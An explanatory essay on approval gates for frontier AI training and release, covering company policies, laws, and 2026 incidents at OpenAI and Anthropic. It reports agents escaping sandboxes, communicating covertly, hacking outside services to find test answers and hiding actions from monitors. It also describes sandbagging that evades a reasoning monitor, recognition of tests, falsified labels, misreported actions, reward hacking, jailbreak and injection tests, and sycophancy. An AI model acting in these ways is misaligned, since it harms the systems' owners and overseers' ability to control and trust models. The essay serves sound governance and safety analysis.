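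The approval rule didn't have to change, because the *Preparedness Framework* never specified which team should compile the reports. The chief executive or a delegate still decides, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. But the reorganisation could affect the information they receive. Constantin argues that no single team now has all of it. A cyber team might report that a model is good at breaking into computers, while another team finds that it sometimes hides its actions from monitors. Someone has to notice that the combination is more dangerous than either finding alone. Jain and the advisory group are well placed to do so if the separate reports contain enough detail.

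OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", in a statement quoted by the Israeli news site CTech. Safety staff who work alongside the people training a model will probably hear about strange behaviour sooner, but they may also find it harder to write that a close colleague's project isn't ready. Nobody outside OpenAI has published evidence on which effect is larger.

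### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Other large developers also assign approval to senior people or committees without naming them. Microsoft's February 2025 framework gives the final decision on deployment to the executive officers accountable for its AI governance, or to their delegates. They receive a written recommendation and must consider whether the staff behind it honestly tried to find out what the model could do.

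Meta's framework from the same month gave the decision to a leadership team, which could approve a release, ask for more testing or require more protections. Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached the framework's highest risk level. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a safety case before the external release of a model that has reached a specified dangerous ability, and applies the same approach to some large internal deployments. A corporate governance body judges whether the safety case is adequate.

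In August 2025, xAI, the developer of Grok, instead proposed a risk owner for each main danger, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. This resembles the role that Campos and colleagues recommend. But a risk owner may not have the authority to stop a release, and one without it could easily end up in the moral crumple zone. All four companies wrote these rules in 2025 and may have changed them since.

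### What outside graders found

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared twelve companies' policies using 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. On decision-making, they checked whether each major risk had an owner, whether a management committee dealt with risk, and whether the company had a protocol for go/no-go decisions and a procedure for escalating incidents.

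Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%. The graders found that companies generally didn't set numerical limits on acceptable risk or specify how capable a model would have to be for them to pause development. Without either, an approver has little basis for refusing a training run or release.

These scores measure written policies, so they don't show how a company behaves when a launch is at stake. A developer could write an excellent protocol and ignore it, or make careful decisions that its policy barely mentions. The graders include Campos and Papadatos, whose own framework was described earlier, so the criteria partly reflect their view of good practice. Anthropic has since replaced the policy version they graded.

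The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks independent experts to grade developers in its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. The index's governance indicators cover a company's legal structure and whistleblowing policies. Good whistleblowing rules might help Tarn's worried engineer get her two pages to the board, but a high governance grade doesn't show that anyone at the company can stop a launch.

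### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how they review risk assessments and protections when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

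SB 53 requires a company to have a procedure and follow it, which is different from requiring it to obtain approval. Suppose Tarn, the invented company, publishes a rule that its safety team will review every model before the chief executive decides. The safety team advises against releasing Tarn 5, and the chief executive releases it anyway. Tarn has still followed its procedure, and would have broken it only if he had skipped the review. SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to ignore its published process, but leaves it free to choose a weak one.

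The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The hypothetical training run in the first section used 6 × 10²⁵, so it would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. California also counts later RL and other retraining, so the same model could cross California's threshold without another large pre-training run.

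A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the EU threshold. The developer could learn this before training starts, since engineers can calculate the number of operations in advance, but doesn't have to wait for permission.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to requiring an approval gate. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. A signatory may continue developing a model, put it on the market or use it only if the company has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The company makes this decision itself, using criteria it has largely chosen. It must also assign responsibility for those risks at different levels of the company, including oversight by the board and ownership by senior managers.

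OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both California's law and the EU code. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the EU, where the Irish company's board oversees systemic risk. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use". The framework doesn't say who gives this approval, and refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how OpenAI decides on deployment.

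A developer's legal framework and its voluntary safety policy may be separate documents. Anthropic, for example, handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy for the measures it considers most important. California can penalise a developer for breaking the framework it published under SB 53. It is less clear whether the state could enforce an approval rule that appears only in a voluntary policy, even if the framework mentions that policy.

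The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027. Like SB 53 and the EU rules, the amended Act doesn't require an identifiable person to sign off before a training run starts.

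### Proposals for licences and emergency stops

California nearly adopted stronger requirements in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047. Before starting to train a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would also have had to sign a statement of compliance each year, though not for each training run.

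Licensing would give the decision, or at least a veto, to someone outside the company. In 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent body. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, is narrower. It would prohibit developers from deploying advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme, which is easier than persuading an official that a model is safe.

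Anthropic supports a form of outside approval in principle. It says third parties should probably decide which frontier developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments are adequate. It suggests that auditors or standards organisations could do this under voluntary agreements until governments set up a system. Anthropic would also spare smaller developers unnecessary work and have countries use similar standards of evidence, so that companies can't gain by moving to the country with the least demanding standard.

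In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI called for California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. The amendment would extend the law to the period before release, but the developer would still decide whether a training run could start.

An outside licence would be most useful where a company's own approver has the least freedom to refuse. A regulator doesn't lose a bonus if a launch is delayed, and it can consider harm to outsiders that the company's accounts leave out. The regulator would still depend on the developer for much of its evidence, and it would need staff who could recognise a weak test. Without them, it might check only that the forms were complete, and the company might treat its approval as proof of safety.

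## What can approval before a training run catch?

Before a training run starts, an approver can check the computers, the training tasks, the monitors and the record of earlier models. She can't check the new model's abilities or behaviour because they don't exist yet. Approval at this stage can therefore catch a badly prepared run, but not a model that develops dangerous behaviour despite good preparation.

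At OpenAI in 2026, a system failure and security monitoring exposed most of the trouble. Gates did more to decide when work could restart.

### What an approver can check

For any run in which the model will use tools, the approver should check how well the model is isolated. Developers have models run code in sandboxes, which are virtual computers meant to keep mistakes and attacks from spreading. She can ask what each sandbox can reach and whether a single failure would let the model out, and she can ask someone to attack the sandboxes. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that when OpenAI had AI agents try to escape from its research environments, they found unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them leave sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet.

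One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but no new version had come out. An approver who asked only whether the latest releases were installed could have been correctly told yes and still missed the flaw.

Security of the weights matters most before pre-training. The approver can ask who can copy the weights and which known security flaws remain. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain.

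The training tasks need checking because RL rewards whatever the scoring program counts as success. If a model can score well by finding the answer key, training teaches it to look for answer keys, a problem researchers call reward hacking. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI recommends cleaning training data with AI agents and manual review, and adjusting the scoring programs to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.

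Impossible tasks can cause similar trouble. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit security flaws. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on an improvised message board during the incident. ExploitGym was an evaluation, but before a training run an approver could ask for a similar list of unsolved training tasks and have the team remove them or give the model a safe way to give up.

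An approver needs to know what share of a run's activity will be monitored, because coverage is easy to overstate. Until August, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier RL runs, and did not apply it to every training run that used tools. If a run involves two million attempts at tasks and monitoring covers 95% of them, 100,000 attempts go unmonitored. The approver should also ask whether a model could avoid the monitors. The Straits Times reports that a pilot review by the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

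The easiest check is for unresolved findings from the previous model. Each team can list any behaviour it saw and couldn't explain, and the approver can refuse to start the next run until somebody has explained it. This check might have mattered more than the others at OpenAI in 2026.

Software can then prevent staff from starting a run without approval. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Control Room does this. Staff must link every research job that uses AI agents to an approved safety case. The job gets an identification number, and each time it requests output from a model, the system checks whether the job still has permission. If Control Room fails, every request is denied. This is a strong way to enforce a decision, but it can't detect when somebody has approved a bad safety case.

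### What appears only during training

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to Internal Model 1, the model mainly responsible. It found that attempts to search for hidden files, inspect network settings and probe the limits of tools had become more common during the run, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also increased.

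OpenAI believes the communication grew out of training in which it deliberately let agents work together. Agents that weren't allowed to work together then found their own ways to do so. An approver who read the training plan in April would have seen a reasonable plan for teaching teamwork, and could not have learned from it that the behavior would spread to agents working on separate tasks.

Someone watching in May might also have missed the increase. OpenAI measured it afterwards, using monitors it had improved with what it learned from its investigation.

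New abilities are also hard to foresee, because a steady improvement in a basic skill can look like a sudden new ability. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and a model must get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes the attack about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). At 95% per step, it completes the attack 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. This example is simplified, since real models can sometimes go back and correct a failed step.

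### How far small runs help

Trial runs are a good way to find faults in the preparation. A team can discover in a day that a scoring program rewards cheating or that a monitor misses half the tool calls. It is harder to use a trial run to forecast what a much larger model will do.

Part of the difficulty is that the small model may completely lack an ability that the large one develops. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites earlier research in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power. A trial at a tenth of the final size could miss a change like that. To address this, OpenAI's original 2023 framework called for testing for dangerous abilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective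 Altruism Forum. Shorter intervals make a surprise less likely, but these tests are run on the large model during training, so they can't inform the decision to start.

Rare behaviour is also easy to miss in a small sample. If one attempt in a thousand includes a message to another agent, a trial of 100 attempts has only about a 10% chance of including one. A trial of 10,000 would almost certainly include several. But a trial with a few agents may not reveal what happens when hundreds of them start answering each other.

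The best recent test of whether small runs predict a large one comes from OpenAI, which relied on a set of smaller runs before restarting its largest RL run on 28 August. Twenty-three days later, a model in training reached the internet. Public accounts describe it only as a research model, so the incident doesn't show that the small runs were misleading about the large one. OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparison of the small runs' predictions with the large run's results. Until a developer publishes one, an approver should treat a clean trial as good evidence about the equipment but weak evidence about the finished model.

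### Why computing power is a poor trigger on its own

Approval can't catch problems in a project that is never submitted for it. Suppose Tarn, the invented company from earlier, requires Joan Pryce's approval for any training run above 10²⁶ operations, a figure taken from California's law. Its next model, Tarn 5, will need 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations in total, and three teams share the work.

| Run | Operations in this run | Running total |
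|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| Further training on computer code | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| RL on programming and security tasks | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |

No single run reaches the threshold, so nobody asks Pryce for approval. The teams may not have been cheating, since dividing the work like this is normal. Tarn could fix the rule by applying the threshold to all the computing that has gone into a model, as California does. Pryce would then have to approve the second run before it began.

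The running total has a loophole too. Tarn could train three specialist models using 8 × 10²⁵ operations each, then sell a product in which they pass work to one another. The product would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, but none of its models would have crossed the approval threshold.

Cheap RL on an already capable model can also fall below an approval threshold. A rule that required approval only for larger models could easily have missed Internal Model 1, which OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

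A training threshold also leaves out the computing a model uses once it is running. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with 500 billion parameters uses about 10¹² operations per token. An agent that writes 10 million tokens on one hard problem uses about 10¹⁹ operations. Letting it think ten times as long raises that to 10²⁰, still only a millionth of the training threshold. Yet OpenAI found that agents using an "incredibly large amount of reasoning effort" were the main drivers of the Hugging Face incident, and that some tried riskier strategies as their effort increased. An approver would need to see the limit on reasoning effort as well as the size of the run.

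OpenAI has proposed measuring the model instead, with shared thresholds based on perplexity and other tests (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. A model that consistently gives a probability of one in eight to the token that actually comes next has a perplexity of 8. Splitting a project into three runs would not change the finished model's score.

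However, InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code. Measuring perplexity would therefore close the loophole for split runs but leave much of the problem with reinforcement learning and reasoning effort unsolved.

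Tarn could require approval when a model's running total passes a limit, when its measured abilities pass a limit, or when a run gives a capable model new tools. This would send Pryce more cases, some of them routine.

### From the first signs to the Hugging Face incident

On 12 May 2026, during a training run at OpenAI, an agent left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent used the same store to reach the internet. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, so staff had caught the problem early. But the leaders who handled the security response in July were unaware of the board and the significance of the messages, and no approval was reconsidered.

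The store next drew attention on 4 July, when heavy agent activity crashed it. The security team closed a security hole, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.

OpenAI's restart was in effect a go/no-go decision. Someone who knew about the late-May sighting could have asked whether the repairs would stop agents from communicating. The repairs did not stop them, and by 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board and regained internet access.

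Over the following days, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, mostly to find answers to the test they were taking. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July, 68 days after the first note, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about unusual credential activity on its own systems. OpenAI's investigators connected this to Hugging Face the next day.

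Approval before the May runs might have partly prevented this. The sandboxes could reach a shared store, and the store could reach the internet. An isolation check should find that sort of connection, and a careful approver might have demanded a store without outside access. She would have been much less likely to predict that agents would use the store as a message board. A release gate would not have helped, because OpenAI never intended to release these research models.

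### The two pauses at OpenAI

After the discovery, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use internet-capable tools. It then considered each type of work separately before letting it resume. OpenAI also quarantined the weights of Internal Model 1. It made these decisions in response to an incident, but every restart now required something close to advance approval.

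On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, and on 18 August it announced the two-week RL pause. Its decision to delay the largest run until 28 August is the clearest example of a gate in OpenAI's record, but it took a serious incident and worrying test results to prompt it.

The 20 September incident showed the limits of those checks. The preparations had missed the configuration error, and a monitor had to catch the model. But OpenAI's monitoring had improved a great deal since the spring, when almost eight weeks passed between the first successful internet access and the alert that led to a full investigation. In September, a person was reviewing the case within 20 minutes.

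OpenAI used the second pause to attack its own defences and fix the weaknesses it found. It resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune. By 30 November the company was referring to the pause as a past event. The evidence for the restart still came mainly from OpenAI.

The extent of the earlier incidents is disputed. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California has sued the company, and the state's attorney general alleges, according to ITPro, that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet, but the number of notifications suggests that checks before training missed more than the two best-known incidents.

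### Safety cases for training

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to development, including training and fine-tuning, as well as to release.

OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September do this for RL runs. The Indian Express describes three parts: alignment training to make harmful actions less likely, containment to stop the model from getting out, and monitoring to catch what goes wrong. The three support each other, as an invented calculation shows. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model tries to escape during a run, a 1 in 50 chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 1 in 10 chance that the monitors miss a successful escape. The chance of an undetected escape is:

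1/100 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1/50,000.

But a model skilled enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If the monitors miss half of all successful escapes, the chance of an undetected escape rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 10,000. An approver therefore has to ask how well the defences would work against a model that capable. OpenAI's testers reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while concealing their activity. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

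The guidelines also deal with evidence that training could spoil. OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to stop further progress if this recognition passes a set threshold. It also wants to keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning could learn to produce it while behaving badly. Tamper-proof transcripts would help investigators work out what an agent had done.

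The September guidelines apply only to RL training. The stage reviews that OpenAI described on 18 November also cover internal and external deployment, and each stage has different protections. During research, OpenAI relies on sandboxes to contain models, and its frontier training environments can no longer access the live internet, as IT之家 reports. During internal deployment, where the model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and monitoring.

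A safety case for training can't be assumed to hold at the next stage. For example, the argument that a model can't reach the internet may be sound during training but fail once an employee connects the model to a browser. The review between stages gives an approver a chance to ask what has replaced the lost protection. OpenAI has published little about how these reviews work in practice, so it is too early to judge whether they change many decisions.

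### Anthropic's pauses

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside evaluator's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Neither an approval gate nor a live monitor had revealed these cases.

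Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August 2026, that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. A selective pause disrupts less work than stopping all training, since researchers can continue with safer tasks. It depends on someone sorting the environments correctly, but a task that looks harmless can still reward cheating.

Anthropic's decision to delay its next pre-training run until January is a better example of a check before training, because the run had not started and no incident had forced the delay. Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its RL environments and pre-training data, and assessing significant new algorithms for safety and ease of monitoring before it uses them in training. It is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. People can inspect or improve all of these before a model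 exists, but the public can't yet tell what evidence would persuade Anthropic to delay the run again in January.

Amodei wants the law to require such risk assessments before training or internal deployment begins, and to let regulators block training if they consider the risk unacceptable.

### Approvals that can lapse

Approval happens once, before training starts, but a large run lasts for weeks. By the second week, the approver's evidence describes an earlier version of the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that early company policies already provided for tests during training and conditions for halting development. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allowed staff to reassess a model if new data surfaced, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. This is weaker than requiring a reassessment, because someone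 still has to decide that the new data matters.

The timing of tests also needs care. Suppose the developer in the first section's example of an 87-day pre-training run first tests the model after using an eighth of the planned computing, then again at every doubling. At a constant rate of computing, the tests fall on about days 11, 22, 44 and 87. The longest gap comes at the end, when the model is most capable. Adding a test every two weeks would keep any gap from exceeding two weeks.

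Before a run starts, an approver can write down the conditions that would reopen her decision. Suppose Pryce approves a six-week RL run at Tarn. Her approval lapses if the model reaches the internet, if monitors cover less than 99% of attempts, if the model passes a hacking test chosen in advance, or if the rate of suspected cheating exceeds twice the trial run's rate. It also expires after two weeks unless she renews it.

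The trial showed suspected cheating in 0.4% of attempts. Pryce renews the approval after two weeks, but in the third week the rate reaches 1.1%, and the system stops the run and saves a copy of the model. The engineers may find that the monitor is faulty or that the model has learned to look for answer keys. The run stays stopped until they explain the increase and Pryce approves a restart. If the run used 20,000 chips at two dollars an hour each, every day of waiting would cost about $960,000. Tarn can afford that for an occasional false alarm, but not every week.

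## What can approval before release catch?

People can test a model by the time a company asks for approval to release it. A release approver can catch faults that nobody could have found before training, such as a dangerous new ability or a habit of going beyond its instructions. She can usually rely on a bad result more than a good one, because the tests may have missed a fault. She also can't see harm that takes months to appear, and she may learn too late about harm from the developer's own use of the model.

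OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which came out the same day as Astra, gives a good idea of the evidence available to an approver at a large developer. It covers capability tests, alignment tests, attempts to defeat the safeguards, and evaluations by outsiders.

### Capability tests

A capability test checks whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as writing a working cyberattack. A model that succeeds has the ability, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may have given it too little time, the wrong tools or a poor prompt. OpenAI therefore treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

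A model's safety training can also hide its abilities. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical laboratory knowledge needed to create a biological threat. Astra got 63% right, well below the 80% expert score that OpenAI uses as a warning level. But it had refused or only partly answered some questions, and when OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%. The adjusted score is probably too high, since Astra might have got some of those questions wrong, but it is the safer one to use because a user who got around the refusals could get any correct answers that Astra had withheld.

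High scores need checking too. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks, but it might have learned about those flaws from its training data. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. A separate assessment led by experts gave much stronger evidence than a test score. In it, Astra attacked a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

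A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to do this on 400 questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would sandbag unprompted. But an approver can't assume that a model did its best just because the monitor flagged nothing.

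### Alignment tests

Alignment tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and put a second answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra did so in none.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, got a more worrying result from a different trap. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked open-source software outside the task, creating fake identities and making useful contributions to a project to win the developers' trust before submitting malicious code. OpenAI reports that Astra behaved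 this way in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards.

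Astra therefore looks safer than Sol on OpenAI's test and more dangerous on AISI's. Both results can be right, because breaking into a nearby server and slipping bad code into someone else's software are different behaviors. An approver with only OpenAI's result would have seen a zero, which is a good argument for outside evaluations. OpenAI summarized AISI's findings in the system card, so its approver probably had them. The company doesn't appear to have explained how the approver weighed the two results.

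Even if a model really does complete 300 test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs. At a million runs a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day.

OpenAI also ran a much larger test based on ordinary work. Astra and Sol each redid the final stage of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees' past use of AI agents. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. Astra's rate of 0.063% is an improvement, but it would still produce about 630 serious flags a day if people gave it a million similar tasks a day. OpenAI also warns that outside users' tasks will differ from its employees'.

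### Attempts to defeat the safeguards

Red-teamers pose as malicious users and try to jailbreak the model, meaning trick it into helping them. If they succeed, the approver knows the model has a weakness, but if they fail, she knows only that those attackers didn't find one in the time they had.

OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol. Part of such a gain can come from the choice of attacks. In a similar set of tests, OpenAI used prompts designed to beat its earlier models, so those models were likely to do worse. OpenAI partly allowed for this by taking half the prompts from an attacking model that it had kept out of Astra's training.

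Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once 54% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁵). Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next. A released product also has other filters. But an approver should still ask for the success rate over many attempts as well as for one.

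The security company Gray Swan tested attacks that place malicious instructions in material the model reads while working. OpenAI reports Gray Swan's estimate that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, down from 27% for Sol.

### When a model recognises a test

These tests are useful only if the model behaves much the same after release. It may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

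Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage in six artificial settings over three days. In one of them, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo also found mentions of being in a test in the written reasoning of 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its maximum setting. The figure for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at the same high setting. Given these rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

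The true rates of recognition may be higher, because a model could recognise a test without writing that down. Astra also tends to write less of its reasoning than Sol, and has more control over what it writes. When AISI asked both models to follow particular rules in their reasoning, Astra complied in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%.

Test recognition doesn't seem to explain Astra's improvement, at least when the model mentions it. In OpenAI's replay of employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had mentioned one, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. The simulation was also fairly realistic. An AI judge that compared real records with simulated ones mistook the simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

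A failure can also be less informative if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be fake, AISI's results are less alarming. But AISI points out that in real incidents, other companies' models have wrongly called parts of their environment simulated and then acted outside their permitted scope. An approver shouldn't assume that a model can reliably tell real targets from simulated ones.

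OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning reveals less to monitors than Sol's did, but says its alignment tests still make it confident about the release. Some of those tests, including the replay of coding tasks, rely on the model's reasoning to judge it, which makes OpenAI's confidence less reassuring.

### Releases that developers stopped or narrowed

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it overstepped its permissions and misreported its actions, which is the clearest recent example of a developer stopping a release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and Codex in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe.

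The new model was less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult, which was an improvement. Mint reports that OpenAI faced a trade-off between persistence and avoiding unauthorised behaviour. This may help explain how a newer model can be less safe than an older one, since a model trained to keep going may do so when it should stop and ask.

The evidence came from OpenAI's own tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report didn't identify the evaluations. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the scores or named the person who made the decision. The basic claim is believable, since a company has little reason to invent a failure that stops its own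 product launch. It is harder to know whether OpenAI would have stopped the model at another time, because the news came eight days after another of its models had reached the internet during training.

The evidence led OpenAI to delay GPT-6 Astra's release and restrict the model's cyber functions. OpenAI expanded its safety testing while it was still unsure whether Astra had critical abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The browser attack and other expert tests later helped convince the company that Astra had them. Before releasing the model on 3 September, OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring.

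AISI, Apollo and Gray Swan had each checked part of the evidence. But OpenAI itself judged that the safeguards had reduced the risk enough, and its published accounts don't name the person who approved the release.

Anthropic also limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. Outside tests support that concern. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that Mythos Preview passed 68.6% of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 48.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's policy gives decisions like this to its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. Outsiders can use AISI's scores to check the model's ability, but not to check whether those two executives chose the right restrictions.

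OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the same tasks, slightly more than Mythos Preview, and OpenAI launched it. So a test score alone doesn't determine whether a company will restrict a release. The two decisions may still be consistent, because risk also depends on a model's safeguards and on who can use it.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, despite having a warning beforehand. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

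According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model's standard test results generally looked good before release. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. The group seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no launch test for it. It chose to trust the users' positive reactions over the testers' unease, and later said this was the wrong decision.

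The A/B test was a poor way to settle the question, because people often like flattery. Training had the same weakness, because OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the rewards. The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy.

A rough calculation with invented numbers gives some idea of how seriously an approver should take testers' unease. Suppose that 10 updates in 100 are bad, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. They would be uneasy about 6 bad updates and 18 good ones. Most of their warnings would be false alarms, but an update they were uneasy about would have a 25% chance of being bad, compared with 10% for updates overall. That seems high enough to justify delaying a change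 of personality for a week while someone investigates.

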